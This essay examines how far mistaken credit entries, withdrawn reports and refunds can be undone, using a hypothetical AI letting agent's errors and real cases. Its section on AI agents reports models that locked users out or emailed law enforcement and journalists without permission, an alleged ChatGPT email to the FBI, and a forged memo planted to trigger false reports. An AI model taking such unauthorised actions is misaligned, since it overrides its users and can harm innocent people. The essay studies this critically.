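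The harm may be slight, or there may be none. A lawyer who knows about two competitors might quote a lower fee, or might decide that the job isn't worth bidding for, and the tenant can't tell which has happened. The tenant can, however, ask three other lawyers separately, which comes closer to restoring the original situation than anything they could say to the first three. This takes some time, and it works only because there are plenty of lawyers, whereas the tenant has just one employer.

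Many messages mix false information with true. The letting agency's email was wrong about the arrears but right that the tenant rents through the agency and had named the manager as a reference. The manager still knows those two facts after a correction about the arrears.

A detailed correction can also disclose more. If the agency proved its mistake by forwarding the tenant's bank statement, or by naming the other tenant whose account received the money, the manager would learn something true that no later message could take back. The agency can instead say that the payment went to the wrong account without saying whose.

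## What remains in a record after a wrong entry is corrected?

A credit agency can completely delete a wrong entry from its files, which nobody can do with a memory. But any lender that has already read the entry keeps its copy and its decision, and that decision can keep costing the tenant money for years.

Suppose the car loan that the tenant applied for on 5 April was for $15,000 over four years. The letting agency's AI agent had reported a missed payment, the credit agency had added it to the tenant's file, and a scoring program had used the file to calculate the tenant's credit score. The score fell below the lender's minimum, so the lender refused. The tenant needed a car to get to work, and on 8 April borrowed the money elsewhere at 14% a year instead of the 8% the first lender would have charged. The second loan costs about $2,100 more over the four years.

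| Link in the chain | Who can change it | Effect of correcting the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Letting agency's ledger | The letting agency | The ledger is right from then on |
| Credit file | The credit agency | Later readers see no missed payment |
| Credit score | The company that calculates it | Later scores leave the entry out |
| Refusal on 5 April | The lender | None, unless the lender agrees to look again |
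| Loan on 8 April | The tenant, by finding a cheaper one | None on the existing loan |

The tenant can limit the damage. If another lender agrees in May to replace the loan at 8%, the mistake will have cost about $75 in extra interest, plus any fees for switching. Other decisions are harder to reverse. If the tenant had applied for a flat instead, the landlord would probably have let it to somebody else by May.

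A credit score can also be wrong when every entry is right. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered the credit agency Equifax to pay a $15 million penalty, partly for selling inaccurate scores. According to the CFPB, Equifax had introduced test code into a live scoring server. Several hundred thousand people had wrong scores, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *CFPB Orders Equifax to Pay $15 Million Fine for Improper Investigations*. Fixing the code made later scores right, but lenders had presumably already used many of the wrong ones.

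### When nobody has read the entry yet

In February 2011, a salesman at a Nissan dealership in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because of a false alert on his credit report. The lawsuit that followed became the U.S. Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The report came from TransUnion, one of the three big credit agencies, and the alert was that Ramirez's name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. It eventually removed the alert, but by then Ramirez's wife had bought the car in her own name and he had cancelled a trip to Mexico.

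Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files contained such alerts. Both sides agreed that, over seven months in 2011, TransUnion sent potential creditors reports on 1,853 of them and none on the other 6,332. A jury awarded the whole group more than $60 million, which an appeal court cut to about $40 million. The Supreme Court then ruled, five to four, that only the 1,853 could claim damages over the inaccurate files, because a federal court can award damages only to people who have suffered a concrete harm. The majority compared an unsent alert to a defamatory letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer.

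Deleting a false alert before anyone asks for the file is much like cancelling an email during Gmail's delay. But the tenant's lender had already read the entry, so the tenant would be in the same position as the 1,853.

However, the ruling doesn't establish that the other 6,332 people came to no harm. Their claims covered 46 months, and the agreed facts covered only seven. All of them had asked TransUnion for copies of their files, which people usually do when they are planning a purchase that involves a credit check. Their lawyers argued from this that TransUnion had probably sent many of the reports to creditors in the other 39 months. The majority called this a serious argument but thought the evidence too weak. It also said that people may ask a court to prevent a harm that is imminent and substantial.

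Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, objected that Congress had already judged such errors to deserve redress, SCOTUSblog reported. *Standing and Privacy Harms*, a critique by privacy scholars, argues that the Court essentially nullified one of the main ways of enforcing many privacy laws, although state courts need not follow the same restrictive rules. The ruling also weakens a credit agency's financial reason to find false entries before anyone has read them, when they are easiest to put right.

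### How a dispute runs in the United States

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives Americans a right to dispute what is in their files. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the credit agency has five business days to pass the tenant's dispute and evidence to the letting agency, which the law calls the furnisher of the information. The credit agency has 30 days to investigate, free of charge, and up to 15 more if the tenant sends further relevant information during those 30 days, unless it has already found the entry to be wrong. A dispute that arrives on 12 April could therefore run until about 12 May, or until late May if the tenant sends another bank statement.

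If the entry is found to be wrong or incomplete, or if nobody can verify it, the credit agency must correct or delete it and tell the letting agency. It must also write to the tenant within five business days of finishing its investigation and enclose a revised report. It can restore a deleted entry only if the letting agency certifies that the entry is complete and accurate, and it must then notify the tenant. A tenant who loses the dispute can add a short statement to the file, and the credit agency must include the statement or a summary of it in later reports containing the entry. The statement helps if a person reads the report, but probably not if the lender's software uses only the score.

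This dispute should be easy to resolve because the letting agency found its own mistake. But if the tenant had complained only to the credit agency, it would have asked the letting agency, whose AI agent would have checked the same ledger, found no March rent and confirmed the debt. An investigation like this tests whether the entry matches the furnisher's records, and here those records were wrong. The CFPB found that Equifax had deferred too much to furnishers in handling disputes, so this scenario is plausible.

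The dispute procedure does not help someone whose negative entry is accurate, such as a tenant who did pay the rent a month late. That person has to wait for the entry to expire. The Act lets credit agencies report most negative items for seven years and bankruptcies for ten, after which they generally have to leave them out.

### Telling the people who have already read it

Correcting the file helps with the next lender, but the tenant also wants the lender from 5 April to know. After a deletion, the Act requires the credit agency to notify earlier recipients of the report, but only if the consumer asks and names them. The right covers anyone who received the report for employment purposes in the previous two years, or for any other purpose in the previous six months. The section on disputes doesn't require a lender that gets such a notice to reconsider its decision. The right doesn't cover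 the tenant's manager, who learned of the supposed arrears from the letting agency's email and never saw a credit report.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts more of the work on the organisation that holds the data. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. Article 17, the right to erasure, also covers some accurate data, such as data the organisation no longer needs for its original purpose. Article 19 requires the organisation to tell every recipient of the data about the correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person asks, the organisation must also tell them who the recipients are.

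| | Fair Credit Reporting Act, dispute procedure | GDPR, Articles 16, 17 and 19 |
|---|---|---|
| What a person can get changed | Entries that are wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify | Wrong data, and some accurate data |
| Who must start the notices | The person, by asking and naming recipients | The organisation that made the change |
| Which recipients hear of it | Those the person names, if they received the report recently enough | All of them, with exceptions for impossibility and disproportionate effort |
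| Where copies escape | Recipients the person forgets or doesn't know about, and older ones | Recipients the organisation can't trace or reasonably reach |

The European rule is better for the tenant, who may not know that an insurer or a landlord also looked at the file in early April. The credit agency knows because it sold them the reports. But Article 19 only requires the agency to tell those recipients about the correction. Article 22 is the GDPR's closest equivalent to a right to reopen the decision. It lets people contest some significant decisions made by a computer without human involvement, which might help if the lender's software refused the loan by itself.

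A correction can also fail to reach the credit agency. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016) describes *Smeaton v Equifax*, a 2013 British case under an older data protection law. Equifax took its bankruptcy data from the London Gazette, the official journal that must publish bankruptcies. The Gazette did not necessarily announce when a court later cancelled a bankruptcy, so Equifax did not update its entry. The Court of Appeal held that a credit agency must take reasonable steps to keep its data up to date but need not guarantee its accuracy. A person could therefore have a court order cancelling their bankruptcy while lenders still saw them listed as bankrupt.

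Search engines make old records easy to find even when the organisation that published them has good reason to keep them. In 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove links to such records from the results for their name. A Spanish man had brought the case over old newspaper notices about the auction of his repossessed home, and the newspaper could keep the notices in its archive. This partial undo is useful because a landlord checking an applicant will usually search by name, but it doesn't change what a landlord saw in a search the week before.

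### How many files are wrong, and how disputes end

The best evidence on how often credit files contain errors is an old study, published in 2012 by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), another US regulator. A nationally representative sample of consumers checked their reports from all three agencies and formally disputed any errors that might matter. The disputes led at least one agency to change a report for 20% of the consumers. Many of these changes made no difference to the person's credit score, but about 5% of consumers had errors that could have made a loan or insurance more expensive.

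That method misses errors that nobody noticed and errors that an agency refused to correct. It may also count some accurate entries as errors, because an agency has to delete any entry it can't verify, even a true one. In an FTC follow-up published in 2015, 121 people from the study who still had an unresolved dispute answered a survey. Of these, 37 now accepted that the disputed information was correct, and 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong. Half of the 84 planned to give up their disputes. The FTC also checked whether deleted entries had come back, and found that they had for two people, about 1% of those whose reports the agencies had changed.

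More recently, Consumer Reports and WorkMoney asked volunteers to check their credit reports, and almost half found errors, according to Kiplinger's *The Hidden Credit Report Crisis That Could Cost You Thousands*. This can't replace the FTC's figure, because people who already suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, still relied on the 2012 study in a June 2026 issue brief, which calls the study a landmark (NCLC, 2026).

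The latest official figures, in the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), count complaints rather than errors. The CFPB received about 5.8 million complaints in 2025 about credit reports and similar consumer reports, and forwarded about 5.3 million of them to companies. The companies closed 51% of these with only an explanation, 40% with non-monetary relief such as correcting an entry, and 0.02%, or roughly 1,000, with monetary relief. So even a successful complaint nearly always corrects the file without compensating the person for harm the entry has already done, unless they sue.

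Someone with one bad entry may complain about the furnisher and all three credit agencies, so the 5.8 million complaints are not a count of wrong entries or of unhappy people. Some firms also charge customers to challenge negative entries, including accurate ones, and the CFPB thinks AI models and agents are adding to the difficulty.

Rates also vary widely between companies around the 40% average. ProPublica (2026) analysed the CFPB's data and found that Experian, the third of the big agencies, resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025. The rate did not fall in the same way at Equifax, the agency that had just agreed to reforms under a binding order. ProPublica links the falls to the Trump administration's cutbacks at the CFPB. The agencies say many complaints are illegitimate, and TransUnion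 says it now sends poorly documented ones from third parties to another internal channel. Illegitimate complaints may explain part of the fall, but Equifax presumably gets many of them too.

ProPublica also describes Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado whose credit score fell by about 85 points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. Sheppard disputed the debt twice with the agencies and then complained to the CFPB, and all three agencies replied that they had verified it as hers. In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail with a letter from the loan's account manager stating that she was not responsible for the debt. TransUnion answered with a postcard saying it believed the dispute had not come from her. She sued in January 2026. Meanwhile, she could not buy a more accessible home to share with her disabled father.

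Sheppard's is a single case chosen by a journalist, but the official data also contain signs of poor record-keeping. According to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of consumers complaining about a credit agency said they had already tried to resolve the problem with it. From 2024 to mid-2025, Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in only about 37% of complaints and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian's figure was close to the 90% that consumers reported. Either many people claim disputes they never made, or some agencies lose track of them. By mid-2025 all three agencies took more than 50 days on average to answer a complaint sent through the CFPB, on top of any time the original dispute had taken, whereas a lender's software can refuse a loan in seconds.

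### Arrests, charges and background checks

Like lenders, employers consult records. At least two-thirds of US employers run background checks, and they are less likely to hire an applicant who has faced a criminal charge, even without a conviction, according to *Does Remediation of Criminal Records Raise Job Prospects?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Several US states now seal or reduce some of these records in the hope of helping people find work.

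Sealing a criminal record changes the official copy, but most employers don't check that copy. *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 806 hiring professionals, 68% of whom said their organisation ran criminal background checks. Of the 382 who also knew how the checks worked, 88% used an outside firm and 8% went to government records. A firm that copied a record before a court sealed it can keep reporting the record until the firm updates its copy. The applicant can dispute the entry, but may learn of the old copy only after losing a job. Any news story about the arrest also stays online, and the United States has no general equivalent of the European right to have a search engine remove the link.

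Agan and colleagues found that removing a record does not, on average, improve people's position in the labour market. Part of the study covered a Pennsylvania law that automatically seals records of charges that did not lead to a conviction. The Clean Slate Initiative, which campaigns for such laws, was a partner in the research and had little to gain from this result, so the finding is somewhat more credible.

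The researchers think a record does its damage early, by pushing someone into worse jobs or none, and that later employers then see the poor work history, which sealing the record doesn't change. Another possibility is that the sealing never reached the background-check firms, but the study's one notable exception makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation. Removing a record did help people get gig work through online platforms, which often screen workers on their criminal records but not on their employment histories. If old copies were still turning up everywhere, the platforms should have gone on rejecting these people too.

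Another possibility is that people don't know their records have changed and so don't apply for better jobs. The same economists tested this in *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (2023), which studied California's Proposition 47, a law that let courts reduce some felony convictions to misdemeanours. When officials reduced people's convictions without being asked, those people's employment did not rise, and telling some of them about the change made no difference. People who had probably requested a reduction themselves did better, but they may already have been looking hard for work.

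If deleting an entry doesn't help someone, the damage may be permanent, or the entry may never have done much harm. In April 2023 the three big credit agencies stopped reporting medical debts below $500. *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports* compared people just above and just below that threshold and found no direct benefit, with enough precision to rule out even small changes in access to credit. The study also found that such debts do little to predict whether someone will default on a loan, so lenders had little reason to care about them. Employers do seem to care about criminal charges, so lasting damage is the better explanation when deleting those charges doesn't help.

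The tenant's false entry lasted eleven days, or a few weeks if the credit agency was slow, so it is much less likely to change the course of a career. The harm depends almost entirely on who read the file in that time and what they decided. The letting agency can't see who read it, but the tenant can ask the credit agency for a list, and the letting agency could offer to write to everyone on it.

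## What happens when a report to an employer or an authority is withdrawn?

Withdrawing a report adds a second message to the recipient's file but doesn't remove the first. The lender that refused the tenant's car loan had no duty to reconsider its decision. A personnel department or public authority, by contrast, may have to investigate the report, keep the papers and sometimes pass them on, whatever the sender now wants.

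Suppose a public housing authority pays part of the tenant's rent. On 1 April the letting agency's AI agent also tells the authority that a stranger seems to be living in the flat, which it inferred from a repair request in an unfamiliar name. The name belongs to the tenant's sister, who is visiting for a week. On 12 April the agency writes to withdraw the report.

An officer at the authority has one letter alleging a breach of the rules and another withdrawing the allegation. The agency might have made a mistake, or it might have realised that it will lose part of its rent if the authority stops paying. The officer can't tell which if the second letter gives no reason, so the officer sensibly keeps checking and visits the tenant.

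A letter explaining the repair request would help the tenant more, just as a detailed correction works better than a denial. The officer may still half believe the allegation, as readers of corrections often do. The letter would also disclose information about the sister that the authority didn't need.

### Who can stop an investigation

In the United States, Title IX bans sex discrimination in education programs that receive federal money. The Department of Education's 2020 regulations under it cover a college's employees as well as its students. If an employee files a formal complaint of sexual harassment and later asks in writing to withdraw it, the college may dismiss the complaint but doesn't have to. The official in charge of such cases can also file a formal complaint when the employee doesn't want to. The college must keep the records of an investigation for seven years.

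A college that receives a formal complaint of harassment must notify both sides in writing, so the person accused learns of it. If the college then dismisses the complaint, it must write to both again and give its reasons. But an employee can also report harassment without filing a formal complaint. The college must then offer the employee support, such as a changed work schedule, and keep a record of its response for seven years, but the regulations don't require it to tell the person accused. Someone could therefore work for years at a college whose files contain an allegation against them and never have a reason to ask about it, even if the employee took the allegation back the following week.

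The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, has a stricter rule. A worker can withdraw a discrimination charge only with the EEOC's consent, which officials can give if the withdrawal would not defeat the purposes of the law. The EEOC must notify the employer within ten days of the charge, and the employer must then keep all relevant personnel records until the matter is over.

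The person who made the report may also be worse off after withdrawing it. By the third week the employer has usually read the charge and knows who filed it. The law forbids retaliation, but a manager may still remember the complaint. The manager whose conduct the charge describes may be worse off too. The EEOC notifies the employer, so the manager learns of the charge only if the employer passes it on, possibly after the worker has withdrawn it.

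### A father's photographs

Sometimes the authority clears the person completely but the harm continues. Kashmir Hill reported one such case in the *New York Times* in August 2022. In February 2021, a San Francisco father she identified only as Mark noticed that his young son's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked the family to send photographs before a video appointment. The doctor diagnosed an infection and prescribed antibiotics, which cured it.

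Mark's phone had automatically copied the photographs to Google, whose software flagged them as possible images of child abuse. Two days after he took them, Google disabled his account. He lost his email, contacts and years of photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google provided his mobile service. He appealed and explained about the infection, but Google refused to restore the account.

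The first recipient of Google's report passed it on. US law requires an online company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearing house, which makes the reports available to the police. Google chooses to search for such material, which the law doesn't require. A company that changes its mind about a report can tell the center, but by then an investigator may already have a warrant.

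The San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in Mark's Google account, including his searches, location history, messages and photographs. He found out in December 2021, about ten months after taking the pictures, when the police sent him copies of the warrants. The investigator had already concluded that no crime had occurred. He had tried to contact Mark, but Google had shut off Mark's phone number and email address.

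Mark asked the investigator to tell Google that he was innocent, but the investigator said he could do nothing. Mark then sent Google the police report himself. Google still refused, and later told him that it would permanently delete the account. Hill described a very similar case in Houston, where the police quickly cleared a father after he showed them his messages with the pediatrician. He didn't get his account back either.

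Google told Hill that it stood by its decisions. Its staff had reviewed Mark's account again and found an older family video that they also considered a problem. A company's rules can reasonably be stricter than the criminal law, so a finding that no crime occurred need not settle whether someone broke them. But the finding undermined the accusation that had led Google to close the account, and Google had no duty to act on the finding.

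Google never withdrew its report. If it had done so and restored Mark's account in March, it still could not have closed the police file. The police could close that file but could not restore the account. Each organisation that receives an accusation makes its own decision about it, so the accused person has to get every one of them to reverse its decision.

### When an AI agent makes the report

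In Mark's case, software flagged the photographs, but a company with staff and an established procedure made the report. An AI agent with access to an email account can write to the police directly.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's testing published in May 2025, describes such a case under "high-agency behavior". In the main passage, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, testers gave the model a scenario in which its users were doing something egregiously wrong, access to a command line, and an instruction like "take initiative". The model frequently took "very bold action". It locked users out of systems, or sent bulk emails to journalists and law enforcement with evidence of the wrongdoing. *Claude 4 You*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gives fabricating data for a drug study as an example of what could set off this behaviour, and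 calls the behaviour completely unintended.

According to Anthropic, this behavior was not new and had appeared only in tests that combined unusually wide access to tools with special instructions to take initiative. The test is therefore poor evidence of how often an ordinary user's assistant would behave this way. Anthropic still advised users to be careful about giving such instructions in situations that could look ethically questionable.

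Anthropic also warned that the behaviour could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. The test is an example, since the model acted on wrongdoing that the testers had invented. Outside a test, someone could plant a forged memo in a company's files so that the company's own agent reports a fraud that never happened. The company would then have to withdraw the accusation from a regulator and every journalist the agent had contacted, all of whom would expect a guilty company to do the same.

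Other models also report misconduct. Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, staged misconduct in front of a range of models and found that the rate of reporting varied widely between model families. The rate rose substantially when the instructions encouraged the model to act morally. It fell when the model had a more complex task, or when it had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow, which gave it an obvious alternative to reporting.

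In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be right in principle, once the model has tried everything else. But it wants Claude to rule this out for now, because it thinks that Claude's judgment isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

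In September 2026 a Reddit user claimed that ChatGPT had emailed the FBI from their connected Gmail account without permission. The story spread after Katie Miller posted screenshots of the Reddit discussion on X on 20 September, and her post had more than 8.2 million views within days, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Allegedly Emailed FBI From Connected Gmail, Vows 'No More' Unauthorised Actions* (2026). The screenshots appear to show ChatGPT admitting to the email and promising not to take such actions again. IBTimes UK found no independent evidence that the message had been sent.

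The screenshots would prove little even if they are genuine. A chatbot can be wrong about what it has done, and a copy of the email in the account's sent folder would be much better evidence. If the email did go out, Gmail's "Undo Send" would not have helped, because it delays only emails sent from Gmail's own interface, and a connected app's emails go out at once. The user could only write to the FBI again to say that their AI had sent the first email, and this second email might well interest an agent more than the first.

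### OpenAI's rule against enforcing the law

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had already prohibited this kind of behaviour in the *Model Spec* (2025), its published description of how its models should behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, the section "No other objectives" allows a model to pursue only goals that follow from its instructions. It excludes "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", with whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. The rule has the highest level of authority in the document, so neither users nor the companies that build on OpenAI's models can override it.

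The same document also applies the idea to private life. If a user is having difficulties with a colleague, the model can suggest ways to approach them, but it must never message the colleague on its own initiative to sort things out. Such a message is a smaller matter than a letter to the FBI, but the colleague, like the FBI, would have learned something from it.

Part of the reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), is that the company does not want its models to treat benefiting humanity as a goal they can pursue autonomously, and does not want to be "adjudicating morality".

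The rule restricts the model but not the company. OpenAI automatically monitors conversations for breaches of its usage policies. After human review, it may refer a case to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. Human review is a safeguard, but Google's reviewers looked at Mark's account and got it wrong.

The rule doesn't help the tenant either. The letting agency had put its AI agent in charge of arrears, so the agent was arguably following instructions when it wrote to the credit agency and the employer. The rule bans agents from reporting people on their own initiative, and mostly protects users from their own assistants. It gives much less protection to someone a user wants to report, even though that person is less likely to know that the agent exists.

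OpenAI published a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A model with more room for judgment might decide it ought to report a fraud, so it matters whether the new version kept the ban.

The ban on whistleblowing probably survived OpenAI's update of its Model Spec, at least in substance. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of whose instructions count fundamentally unchanged. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines human agency. The new version also tells models not to get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly,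 which would presumably stop an agent from asking another agent to send the email. These passages are consistent with a ban on whistleblowing, but they don't settle whether the new version still mentions it explicitly, as the old one did.

### Why a report should be hard to withdraw

There is still a good case for making reports permanent. People who report harassment, violence or fraud often depend on or fear the person they have reported. If complainants could cancel a report just by asking, the accused would have a reason to pressure them into doing so. The EEOC's power to refuse a withdrawal makes such pressure less useful, because a frightened worker can truthfully tell the employer that the decision is not the worker's alone.

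Keeping a withdrawn report also lets an authority notice a pattern. If three employees each report the same manager and withdraw within a month, an office that deletes withdrawn reports will treat a fourth report as the first. These records can also protect the accused. If one person has made and withdrawn five allegations against a neighbour, the neighbour will want the authority to know about all five.

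Some reports are right. According to Москва 24's *ChatGPT передал в ФБР переписку с мужчиной, угрожавшим убить возлюбленнную* (2026), a Russian news report from August, the FBI received a man's ChatGPT conversations after he had threatened to kill a woman. She confirmed that he had been stalking her and gave the police screenshots of his threats. The headline credits ChatGPT, but under OpenAI's stated policy the referral would have come from OpenAI after human review. It would be hard to argue that the man should have been able to get the referral withdrawn.

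How far this argument goes depends on how much an investigation harms an innocent person. Suppose that out of every 100 withdrawn reports, 80 were mistakes and 20 were true reports whose senders gave in to pressure. Closing all 100 cases would abandon 20 people who needed help, while pursuing them all would mean investigating 80 innocent people. If an investigation starts with a phone call, most of the 80 would probably accept that so that the 20 get help. They might not accept a warrant for years of their messages, or the loss of an account during the inquiry.

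An authority that refuses to delete a report also doesn't have to keep it secret. It can tell the accused about the report once that is safe, put the withdrawal next to the allegation so that readers see both, and send the outcome to everyone who received the original. The investigator in San Francisco could have written to Google without weakening protection for any complainant.

How much weight an authority should give to the withdrawal of an AI agent's report depends partly on whom the agent reported. When an agent reports its own user, the user usually controls the account and can have a withdrawal sent in the agent's name within minutes. A fraudulent company and an innocent one would both do this at once, so the authority learns almost nothing from the withdrawal and has good reason to ignore it. When the letting agency withdraws its agent's report about the tenant, the authority has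 less reason to suspect a cover-up, though the rent subsidy gives it some. A user whose agent has wrongly reported them is therefore worse off than the tenant, because the person best able to explain the mistake is also the suspect.

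## Does a refund or an apology put the person back where they were?

The letting agency's AI agent charged the tenant's card a $40 late fee on 1 April. This looks like the easiest of its actions that day to reverse, because the agency can send the $40 back. Whether the refund puts the tenant back where they were depends mostly on how much money they had.

Suppose the tenant's account held $60 that morning. The fee cut it to $20, so a $55 phone bill bounced on 3 April. The bank charged $30 for the failed payment, and the phone company added $15 for lateness. The refund on 12 April returns the $40, but the tenant is still $45 worse off than if the agent had never charged the fee. If the phone company also cut off service for a few days, the tenant may have missed a call offering an extra shift and would never know. A tenant with $4,000 in the account would have paid the phone bill despite the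 fee, so refunding the $40 with about five cents of interest would fully restore that tenant's position.

The letting agency's records are the same for both tenants, showing $40 coming in and $40 going out. The agency can refund the fee as soon as it finds the mistake, but it will learn about the other $45 only if the tenant mentions it or an employee asks.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency caused losses like these on a much larger scale. Its computer system, MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), automatically found that some people who had received benefits between October 2013 and August 2015 had committed fraud, though many of them had not. The agency first estimated that the automatic findings had affected more than 40,000 people, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

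Some of them sued in 2015, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. According to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022), they alleged that the state had wrongly seized their paychecks, tax refunds and other assets without due process. People on low incomes often plan around a paycheck or a tax refund, so losing one is more like the bounced phone bill than a deduction from savings.

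In January 2024 a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement. About 3,000 people were to share it, according to Carr (2024) in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. That averages roughly $6,700 each, before any legal costs.

The class was much smaller than the 40,000 because Michigan's Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that only people from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 could take part. Someone whose wages the state began taking in February 2015 was excluded, although the accusation was just as false. Some others outside the class may have lost no money or got it back another way. The judge congratulated the lawyers on a "100 percent settlement or better" for the people they had been able to represent.

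Carr describes the payments as more than 100% of what the agency had falsely claimed. A lawyer for the class made a stronger claim to Bridge Michigan, in *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*, that members would get more than 100% of their losses. Some members had waited nine years. If one of them had borrowed $1,000 in March 2015 to replace seized wages, at the 14% the tenant pays on the car loan, and had repaid none of it, the debt would have grown to about $3,250 by March 2024. A payment slightly above the sum seized would not cover that.

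The lawyer also said that people who had gone through a "traumatic life event" because of the accusation would receive substantial extra money. Attorney General Dana Nessel, the state's own lawyer, called the settlement long overdue relief but said it "cannot undo the hardships" people had faced (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2023).

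### When money replaces the loss, and when it offers something else

In 1989 the philosopher Robert Goodin distinguished two kinds of compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives people back the means to pursue the same ends as before. Ends-displacing compensation offers them other satisfactions, so they may be as well off overall but have to pursue different ends. Repaying seized wages is means-replacing. Paying someone extra because of a traumatic event is mostly ends-displacing, since the money can't undo the event.

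Madock (2021), in *The Irreplaceability of Place*, applies the distinction to residents of small island states who lose their homeland. Many possessions are valuable only as tools. Madock would not regret losing a computer if it were replaced and the work on it was backed up. But a homeland also has historical, personal and sacred value, and Madock argues that both kinds of compensation for losing it are inadequate, impossible or inappropriate. Offering other satisfactions instead may sometimes add to the harm.

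The tenant's losses are much smaller but divide in a similar way. Money is a means to other ends, so $85 would replace the fee and the two charges it caused. If the letting agency offered a week's free rent because the tenant's manager now thinks less of them, the tenant would be getting money in place of a good reputation at work. A tenant who had asked for a letter to the manager might reasonably see the offer as an attempt to buy them off.

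A payment that would have put someone back where they were may only compensate them for the loss if it comes too late. Back wages that arrive within a month pay the rent on the flat someone lives in. After an eviction, even a larger sum can only pay for a different flat, perhaps in a different school district.

Even perfect compensation has a limit. In *Compensation and redistribution*, Goodin (2010) calls compensatory justice "profoundly conservative" because it standardly restores some earlier state of affairs, however bad that was. A full repayment returns the tenant's account to $60, and the next wrong charge will do the same damage.

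### What courts call irreparable

When someone asks a judge to stop an action before a trial, the judge has to decide in advance whether money could compensate for the harm. In the United States, a person who wants this kind of order, a preliminary injunction, normally has to show that they would suffer irreparable harm without it. A leading case on lost pay is the Supreme Court's *Sampson v. Murray* (1974).

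Jeanne Murray was a probationary program analyst at the General Services Administration, which looks after federal buildings. On 20 May 1971 she got a letter saying her job would end nine days later. She believed her managers had relied on something from her previous job at the Defense Intelligence Agency, in which case the rules gave her a right to reply in writing before she was dismissed. She appealed to the Civil Service Commission, but it had no power to delay a dismissal. So she asked a federal court to keep her in her job until the commission ruled, and the court did so.

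The Supreme Court reversed this by six votes to three. Federal law entitled wrongly dismissed employees to back pay, and the majority held that a temporary loss of income is not usually irreparable injury if the person will recover the money later. It thought a ruling in Murray's favour would fully correct any damage to her reputation. In a footnote, the majority added that having few savings or trouble finding another job would not be enough either, however severely these problems affected a particular person, because most people who lose a job face them. It left room for an exception in a "genuinely extraordinary situation".

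Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, pointed out that many employees could not buy food or pay the rent after a few weeks without income, and that some had waited several years for their back pay. He called back pay "scant justice" for someone who had been evicted in the meantime. Justice William Douglas was more concerned with reputation. He wrote that clearing someone's name often "never catches up with the stigma of the accusation". In 1974 he was already worried about computers that could instantly retrieve the record of an arrest based on mistaken identity.

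The majority's rule is easier to defend as a rule for courts than as a description of harm. The government has good reasons to want control over its own staff, and if ordinary hardship counted as irreparable, judges could end up suspending a large share of dismissals. That is a reason for a court to wait, but it doesn't show that back pay restores anyone. The fact the majority set aside matters most for the tenant, because a low bank balance turned a $40 mistake into an $85 one. Using the legal category to decide which of an agent's actions are reversible would therefore leave out the most important information.

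Judges have recently applied similar reasoning to privacy. Three organisations representing seven million Americans sued to keep the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, from seeing their members' personal data. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeal court, said the organisations originally argued only that handing over the data was itself unlawful, not that DOGE had misused it. According to an opinion in the case quoted by the Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, it was difficult to call the violation irreparable because a court might later award money damages or a "reparative permanent injunction". Even if such an injunction made officials delete their copies, it couldn't make them forget what they had read.

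Cass Sunstein's article on irreparability as irreversibility suggests a better way to sort these cases. According to *Sunstein on Irreparability, Irreversibility, and Injunctions* (Comparative Patent Remedies, 2018), a loss may be irreversible because what someone lost is different in kind from other goods, but that may not justify a court order unless judges also don't know how to price the loss and won't know later. Some condition like this is necessary because time runs only one way, so every loss is irreversible in a sense, as Sunstein notes in *Irreversibility* (2010). The tenant will never get back the eleven days without the $40. Nobody needs to treat those days as irreparable, because anyone with the tenant's bank statement can work out what they cost, but nobody can do that for the damage to the manager's opinion.

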